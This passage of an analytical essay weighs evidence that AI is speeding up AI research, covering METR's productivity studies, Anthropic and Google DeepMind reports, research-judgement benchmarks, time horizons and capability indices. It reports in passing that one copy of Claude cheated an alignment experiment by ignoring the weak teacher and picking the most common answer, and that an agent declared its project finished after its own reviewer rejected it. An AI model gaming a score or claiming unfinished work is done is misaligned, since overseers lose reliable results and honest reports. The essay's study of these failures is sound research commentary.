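METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

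A study can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 10 percent less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of more than half. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the study finds a saving of only 10 percent. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for this reason. It also found that developers who ran several agents at once could hardly say how long any one task had taken.

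After the experiment ran into problems, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. A researcher can now build an interactive dashboard very quickly, for example, but it may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was under way at that time, although it involved different people doing different work.

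Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, which is an obvious weakness. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its other figures suggest how much smaller the real gain might be.

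Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have spent that long on them. In the 2025 survey, employees said that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done.

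Anthropic worded a later poll to exclude such work. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about self-reports.

Even if the fourfold figure is correct for each person, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of research as a whole. If coding took 40 percent of a project's time, and AI makes coding eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the project goes only about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit with code review, and also with ideas, since its employees now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue.

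The August Risk Report, which estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up by less than a factor of two, also attributed a "large majority" of the company's merged code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). So a company can truthfully report eight times the code, four times the output per person and less than twice the research speed. Research speed is the measure that bears on whether AI development is accelerating, and the effect on it is still large.

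### Mistakes to avoid

Lines of code, or anything else that AI has made easy to produce, are a poor measure of how much of AI development AI now does. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on pace for 14 billion in a year. Software does not appear to have improved fourteen times as fast. A simple count also includes code that isn't new. When the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it avoided overstating the work by leaving out code that developers had written elsewhere and imported in one go, as well as code that they had withdrawn and then put back.

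Self-reports can overstate how much AI helps, though Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions as both valuable and easy to collect. METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers instead of the people doing the work. Surveys can still show a trend if people exaggerate by a similar factor each year.

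Using an AI model to grade the work of a similar model is a less obvious mistake. The 76 percent success rate comes from a Claude model that grades Claude's sessions. The grader may miss the same errors that the agent missed, and it can't take into account a bug that surfaces a month later. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier, but counts only tasks whose real outcome it can establish. That makes the grades more trustworthy but excludes the unclear cases, which are probably the messier ones. Either company could check its grader by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions some weeks later.

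Finally, less review doesn't necessarily mean the work is more reliable. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude has surely improved, but corrections would also fall if staff checked its work less closely. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same total time reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention, and corrections per line will fall even if the code is no better. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, but by the company's own analysis it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The number of faults found after the code is in use is a better measure of reliability. The rise from 1 to 26 percent needs the same check, because people may be supervising AI lightly either because it needs no more supervision or because they don't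 have time to give it more.

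## Whether AI can choose and judge research, not only carry it out

How much supervision an AI system doing research needs depends on its judgement, which people in the field often call "taste". This means choosing problems worth working on, choosing the next experiment, and knowing which results to trust. Judgement is the part of the autonomy test that matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a system that has it could direct its own improvement, while even a system that runs every experiment perfectly is only an assistant without it. AI has improved much faster at choosing experiments than at choosing problems.

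### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic has published three measurements of how well Claude conducts research. The simplest is the exercise in speeding up training code, in which Claude's speedup rose from 3-fold to 52-fold within a year. People supplied the starting code, the goal, and the checks that a faster version had to pass. Claude chose which changes to try, but it could time each one and see at once whether it helped. The exercise therefore tests persistence and engineering skill at least as much as judgement.

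Another experiment left more to Claude. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in AI safety, which is how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher that makes mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model after the weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

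Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75 percent recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23 percent. The copies of Claude worked for five more days, or 800 hours between them, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. They came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. But they also spent about seven times as many hours on the problem, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days.

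People chose the problem and the scoring method, and gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight the training data get. Without these starting points, the copies all settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. People also had to catch cheating. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.

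On tasks the copies had not worked on, the best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way and thinks the trial may have been too limited. It also warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

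Anthropic's remaining measurement covers a single decision, the next step in a research session. It used 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. People had supplied the problem and much of the investigation before the model chose a step.

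The bigger problem is that Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models chose better only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, a model would choose better than the researcher half the time only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Anthropic presents the result as a way to compare models over time, and it is reasonable evidence that they are improving.

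*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a fairer comparison with people. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, runs the experiments, so a model gains nothing from being a good programmer. The eight tasks are unpublished and include selecting data to train a language model. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task set the standard.

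Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly like reaching in 17 hours a score that took an expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. AI can therefore already choose experiments better than good human researchers when the problem is fixed and the score is reliable.

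Most problems in frontier AI research don't come with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts could still see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative efficiency.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' solutions didn't contain one either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

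### Knowing which results to trust

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The best human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

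This weakness does more harm as experiments get easier to run. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ideas, none of which works, and random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The luckiest idea will appear to improve the score by about 3.2 points, and an agent that trusts single runs will build on it.

Misplaced trust can ruin a whole project, as Narayanan and his colleagues saw in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is facing data unlike those it started with. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for model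 use, and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale.

The agent's paper on personas scored 2, a reject, and the other scored 1, a strong reject. The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, got disappointing results, and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

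Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model made many of the same mistakes, but it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, by using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

The study has no comparable human baseline, because nobody gave people the same questions and six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on them and used far more computing power, and a competent researcher might also fail to write a publishable paper in a week. But a shortage of time can't explain why an agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. The graders knew that AI had written the papers they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is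 near.

Newer models still have trouble checking their own work. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 physics research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of 168 attempts. Experts who read the attempts attributed the failures mainly to a lack of rigour, such as checks that assumed the result they were meant to confirm. Missing expert intuition came next, and ignorance of physics was a smaller problem.

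### Choosing the problem

It can take years to find out whether a research problem was worth choosing, so there is little direct evidence about how well AI chooses problems. Researchers have instead compared AI's choices with expert opinion, later publications or the results of quick trials.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgments with expert opinion by asking which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, and most models did little better than chance. Other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time. That figure overstates how much researchers generally agree, because the test included only pairs with a clear difference in score, from researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt confident. Before the discussions, agreement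 among the researchers was only 53 percent.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. However, this method rewards predicting what other people will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a failure.

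*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well six models choose among quick experiments. For each of seven recent papers on language processing, each model proposed five small experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then ran all five, and AI auditors judged their value. The model's first choice was the most valuable experiment in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did about as well, so there is no good evidence that the ranking helped. The study did not test human researchers, who might not rank their ideas any better.

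The clearest contrast between designing research and choosing it comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. According to 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of the comparisons on study design, but no OpenAI model won half of those on the choice of question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on questions. A good human researcher could also lose to Snyder slightly more often than they won. The more telling result is that study design improved suddenly in early 2026 while the choice of questions hardly improved.

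### What the mathematical results show

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This is evidence about judgement because searching for a proof requires deciding which approach to pursue and when to give it up.

On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method runs in time proportional to the size of the network and doesn't rely on random choices. Computer scientists had decided long ago that this problem was important, and GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the strategy for solving it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked the proof themselves,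 then simplified and clarified it.

Eleven days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Again, the model answered a question that people had posed. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that this time a computer did the checking, because the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step.

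AI can therefore supply the strategy for some of the hardest problems people have set, and the view that it can only tune and recombine what people give it is no longer plausible. But AI did not have to work out which problem was worth solving in either case, and everyone had already agreed on what would count as a solution.

Some of this ability should carry over to AI research, because parts of AI research also have answers that a computer can check, such as whether training code runs faster. Each of the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2* (2026) starts from a computer science paper whose main contribution has been deleted from the code, and agents have to do better than the original. They can submit several attempts and get a score for each. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58 percent of its runs. A model that learns when to abandon a line of proof may also get better at abandoning bad experiments.

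The rest may not carry over. If one of ten thousand attempted proofs is correct, the checker will find it, but ten thousand noisy experiments produce many false successes that somebody has to recognize. A proof also stays true, whereas a training method that works on small models may fail on a large one, as Claude's best method apparently did on Sonnet 4. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

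### One more skill, or the bottleneck

People who expect AI to develop research judgement think it will learn this through training, as it has learned other skills. Anthropic points out that AI systems used to be bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, then became good at both. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and they note that companies may not have been training for it directly. The models' final scores relative to the experts', which aren't adjusted for computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months.

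Anthropic also argues that AI may not need much taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If experiments are cheap enough, an agent might also run so many that it finds what a researcher with excellent taste would have found directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, offers some support for this. Its agents proposed training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. But the agents could use public benchmarks to check whether a method had worked, and without such a score, running more experiments mostly produces more results for somebody to judge.

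The opposing view is that judgement is the bottleneck, because models learn from feedback and get very little on their choice of problems. It may take years to learn whether a choice was good, and experts often disagree in the meantime. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the missing feedback if they could reliably tell good research from bad. The reviewers in their study were right to reject the agents' drafts, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right just as often.

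A bottleneck in judgement would also matter more as AI took over the rest of the research. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important limits on progress.

The evidence supports the first view on choosing experiments, where AI has gone from far below experts to above them in about three years. It favours the second view on choosing problems, though the tests are crude and nobody has run them for long. How much this weakness slows AI development depends on how much of the work is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from raising a known score, people could choose the problems in an afternoon and leave AI to work on them for months. If the largest gains come from questions nobody had thought to ask, human judgement will hold back the whole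 process until AI can match it.

### An experiment that could settle it

Kanke proposes giving an AI agent and human researchers the same fixed research budget, which each would divide among their own experiments and reallocate as results come in. An AI company could run this test on a scale that would settle most of the dispute.

1. Its best model and its senior researchers each choose a set of research programmes, with equal computing power and no sight of each other's choices.
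2. The same AI agents carry out all the programmes, so only the choices differ.
3. After a year, the company tests the results on a full-sized model and measures how much computing power they save in reaching a given level of capability. The people who do the measuring don't know who chose what.

AI and people would each need to choose many programmes, because a few big successes account for much of the value of research. Suppose one programme in ten succeeds, and both sides are equally good at choosing. With ten programmes each, there is a 45 percent chance that one side has at least one success and the other has none. The company could easily mistake this for a difference in judgement. With fifty programmes each, such a result would be very unlikely.

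If the AI's programmes won clearly, and won again the following year, judgement would no longer be a reason to keep people in charge of the research, although safety still might be. If they kept losing while the models improved at everything else, judgement would be a real bottleneck. If the results were a draw, a company could still save its researchers' time by letting the AI choose the research.

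A company that ran this experiment might keep the result secret, but it would probably let AI allocate more of its computing power. In early 2026, METR looked at how four leading companies used agents and, according to Kanke, saw no sign that agents were choosing the research agenda or deciding budgets at any of them. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

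## Whether AI progress is speeding up

The acceleration test is whether AI progress has sped up by more than added computing power, money and staff explain. A company could let AI make every research decision and still fail this test if its models improved no faster as a result. Anthropic has probably passed it by a modest margin, based on the published evidence, while Google DeepMind says its own progress has not sped up significantly.

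### How to run the test

1. Choose a measure of capability and score successive models on it.
2. Fit a trend to the older scores.
3. Check whether the newer scores climb faster than that trend, which would show up as a bend in the line.
4. Work out how much of the bend comes from bigger inputs, and subtract it.

The last step can reverse the conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a company knows that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 20 points to its capability index if the software stays the same. Better software adds another 4 points a year. The company's computing power grows about 3.2-fold a year for two years, then tenfold a year for two more.

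| Year | Computing power | Index | Points from added computing power | Index without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 114 | 10 | 104 |
| 2 | 10 | 128 | 20 | 108 |
| 3 | 100 | 152 | 40 | 112 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 176 | 60 | 116 |

The index rises by 14 points a year at first and by 24 points a year later, a speedup of about 70 percent. All of that speedup came from the chips the company bought, since the last column rises by 4 points every year.

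This calculation depends on the figure of 20 points being accurate. If the company assumed that ten times the computing power added only 15 points, the last column would rise by 6.5 points in each of the early years and by 9 in each of the later ones. The company would then report a speed-up of about 40 percent that never happened. The effect of extra staff is even harder to subtract, because hardly anyone knows how many points a hundred more researchers add.

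A bend can also appear when no company's growth has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's own growth rate increased. A chart of the best model from any company has the same weakness, because the line will bend whenever a company that improves faster takes the lead. Running the test on one company at a time is therefore safer.

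### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

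Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 10 percent of six-hour tasks. Its 50 percent time horizon is one hour. On a curve fitted to these success rates, its 80 percent time horizon is about 19 minutes.

A time horizon of one hour doesn't mean the agent can do any hour of a professional's work. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

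METR initially found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time had possibly shortened to four months in 2024, which is growth by a factor of 8 a year. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The table combines figures that Tadepalli quotes from that update with others from METR (2026).

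| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Enlarged set, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Enlarged set, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Enlarged set, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The time horizon has clearly been growing faster in recent years, but how much faster is much less clear. METR explains that changing the tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4. Estimates for single years are even less certain. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days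 for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, both well above what METR later calculated for the whole period since 2024.

AI's help with research probably isn't the main reason for the bend around 2024, which came before Anthropic launched Claude Code. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, points to reinforcement learning instead, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows threefold. Its share would be 3 percent after one year, 11 after two and 37 after three. It would exceed the whole budget in the fourth year, so its growth has to slow before then. A bend that comes from a change in how companies use their chips is therefore temporary.

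Completing the test requires separating the growth due to computing power from the growth due to better algorithms. Tadepalli uses an earlier estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. With total growth of 6.9 times a year, computing power alone would have multiplied the time horizon by 2.8 a year, and better algorithms by 2.4. But an average share can't show whether the algorithmic part has sped up. If algorithms had the same 46 percent share when growth was 3.3 times a year, they multiplied the time horizon by only 1.7 a year then, and their contribution has since sped up. If their share used to be larger, it may not have. Even a speed-up in algorithms might be due to companies hiring more researchers and running more experiments.

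### When the tasks run out

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its time horizon lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on its results on a handful of them. This is a serious problem for testing whether progress is speeding up, because a recent change in the trend would appear in the newest models, whose scores are the least reliable.

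Longer tasks are expensive because each requires days or weeks of paid professional work. They also can't be made by combining short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a company could split them among a thousand agents.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update introduces much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.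 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On this measure, steady exponential growth doesn't count as acceleration. The tasks that require judgement are more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development, but they are too new to have a trend.

### Capability indices

An index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the published results. This lets readers compare a model that gets 95 percent on an easy test and 20 percent on a hard one with a model that took only one of them. When an old benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it, provided enough models have taken both.

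*METR Time Horizons* reports that this index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. This is consistent with the faster growth in time horizons, but the two measures aren't independent. Both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most, and companies choose what to train for partly by looking at popular benchmarks.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came later. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of the pace since October 2025 to the pace in the 19 months before, which was already fast by Epoch's measure. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the latest internal models, and that METR's overall range for how much faster capabilities are advancing is about 1.3 to 3. He also writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because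 they were looking for it.

The shape of the bend is open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This matters for the fourth step of the test because Mythos is Anthropic's largest family of models, so much of the jump may reflect the computing power that went into a bigger model. Any effect of AI on the pace of research would have to appear in the steeper slope.

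METR tried to separate the causes of the acceleration and concluded, according to Mowshowitz's summary, that most of it was probably due to AI. The people who made this judgement had seen the company's internal data, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Their judgement is still better evidence than a chart of scores alone, which cannot show who did the research.

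### The computing power needed for a fixed result

AI progress can be measured by picking a result that models have already reached, such as a test score or a given training loss, and tracking how much less computing power it takes each year. Unlike measuring how much better the newest model is, this removes the effect of bigger training runs. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit is also based on training loss.

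Tadepalli's central estimate is that the amount of work AI can do per unit of computing power, on tasks it can already do, grows about 2.5 times each year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model good enough to reach a given milestone falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the milestone. Prices fall faster partly because they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies.

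With estimates that far apart, a doubling in the pace of software progress could easily go unnoticed. A company could measure the pace more accurately from its own records if it retrained an old model every year with its newest methods and noted how much less computing power it needed. But after a few years, matching the old model would be trivial, and the company would have to switch to a harder target. If the computing power needed for the old target fell threefold a year and that needed for the new one falls sixfold, software research may have sped up, or the new target may have had more room for improvement.

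### What Google DeepMind found

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October with the model of that name, contains the clearest negative result from a leading company. Its section on automated AI research has two main findings:

- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Google DeepMind's internal capability index has risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributes this to more computing power and organisational investment.
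- Parts of the work are becoming automated, "but humans remain involved". AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

The first finding follows all four steps of the acceleration test. Google DeepMind had a measure and a trend, saw a score above the trend, and explained it by bigger inputs. The explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much computing power went into Argon and its predecessors, and how many points that computing power added. The start of a real acceleration would also look like a single score above the trend. Google DeepMind also had a reason to prefer its explanation, because its own framework would have required stricter security and a safety case for a substantial acceleration.

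Google DeepMind's figure of 88 percent measures autonomy more than speed. It counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person mostly wrote. Engineers could be involved in nearly every change and still finish ten times as many as before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that the available data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far AI research is automated in practice. Google DeepMind's figure, by contrast, describes real work, so it would be worth publishing every quarter.

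### Can Kavukcuoglu also be right?

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict the report. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that he also credited it with a faster launch schedule. AI now helps researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and fix faults, but Kavukcuoglu did not say that the loop runs on its own, so what he described is assisted self-improvement.

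The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose Google DeepMind's index rises by 10 points every year, but ideas have become harder to find, so people alone would have raised it by only 7 points this year. If AI supplied the other 3, it was a major factor in the gain, even though the index rose at its usual rate.

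In that example, progress is over 40 percent faster than it would be without AI, but no faster than it was last year. The comparison with a company that has no AI shows how much AI helps. The comparison with last year shows whether that help is growing fast enough to overcome everything that slows research down, which an intelligence explosion would require.

The faster launch schedule does not necessarily mean that AI progress is speeding up, because a company can release more versions of a model without advancing the frontier any faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they may share much of the same research.

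Something may also have changed in the seven weeks between the report and the interview, but that is hardly enough time to establish a new trend. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had made capabilities rise faster than they used to, he does disagree with his company's report. Google DeepMind could clear this up by publishing the index scores of all four models and the computing power used to develop each.

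### The scale can decide the answer

Even with perfect data, two people can look at the same progress and disagree about whether it is steady. Ord's example is chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use, but exponentially in their odds of winning. The two are related by

odds of winning = 10^(difference in Elo points / 400)

if one ignores draws. A program that gains 40 points a year improves by the same amount every year on the Elo scale. Its odds against a fixed opponent rise by 26 percent a year, which is exponential growth. In the equation from earlier, where the rate of improvement is k × A^p, the same program has a p of 0 if A is its Elo rating and a p of 1 if A is its odds.

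Capability indices like Epoch's resemble Elo ratings, with tests in place of opponents. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by roughly the same factor. If Google DeepMind built its index in a similar way, the "steady" progress it reports and the "exponential" progress METR reports could be the same trend on different scales.

Time horizons have a more natural unit, but that doesn't settle which increases represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, argues that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, a model series whose time horizon grows tenfold each year is improving by more each year, even though METR's usual chart shows a straight line.

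Some findings hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order:

- Dates. If a company expected to reach the level of some model in 2028 and reached it in 2026, it was two years early however anybody scores the model.
- The time needed to cover the same stretch. If going from one model to the next took six months with AI and would have taken a year without it, AI doubled the speed over that stretch.
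- The computing power needed for a fixed result. A company that needs a third as much as last year has tripled its efficiency, and no choice of capability scale enters into it.
- A sudden change of pace. At a sharp corner in the line, a smooth change of scale stretches the slopes just before and just after it by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

A comparison between different parts of the index does depend on its scale. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year requires such a comparison, and METR's figure of 1.9 mostly does too, because METR compared average slopes over many months, during which the models moved to a higher part of the index. Someone could accept every score on the chart and still deny that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but they would have to believe that a point gained after October 2025 represents only about half as much progress as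 a point gained before it.

A safer question would be how long Anthropic would have needed to build its latest model without help from AI. The answer would be in months, a unit that stays the same at every level of capability. But nobody can observe that time directly, so estimating it requires the kind of access to a company's internal records that METR had at Anthropic.

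## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

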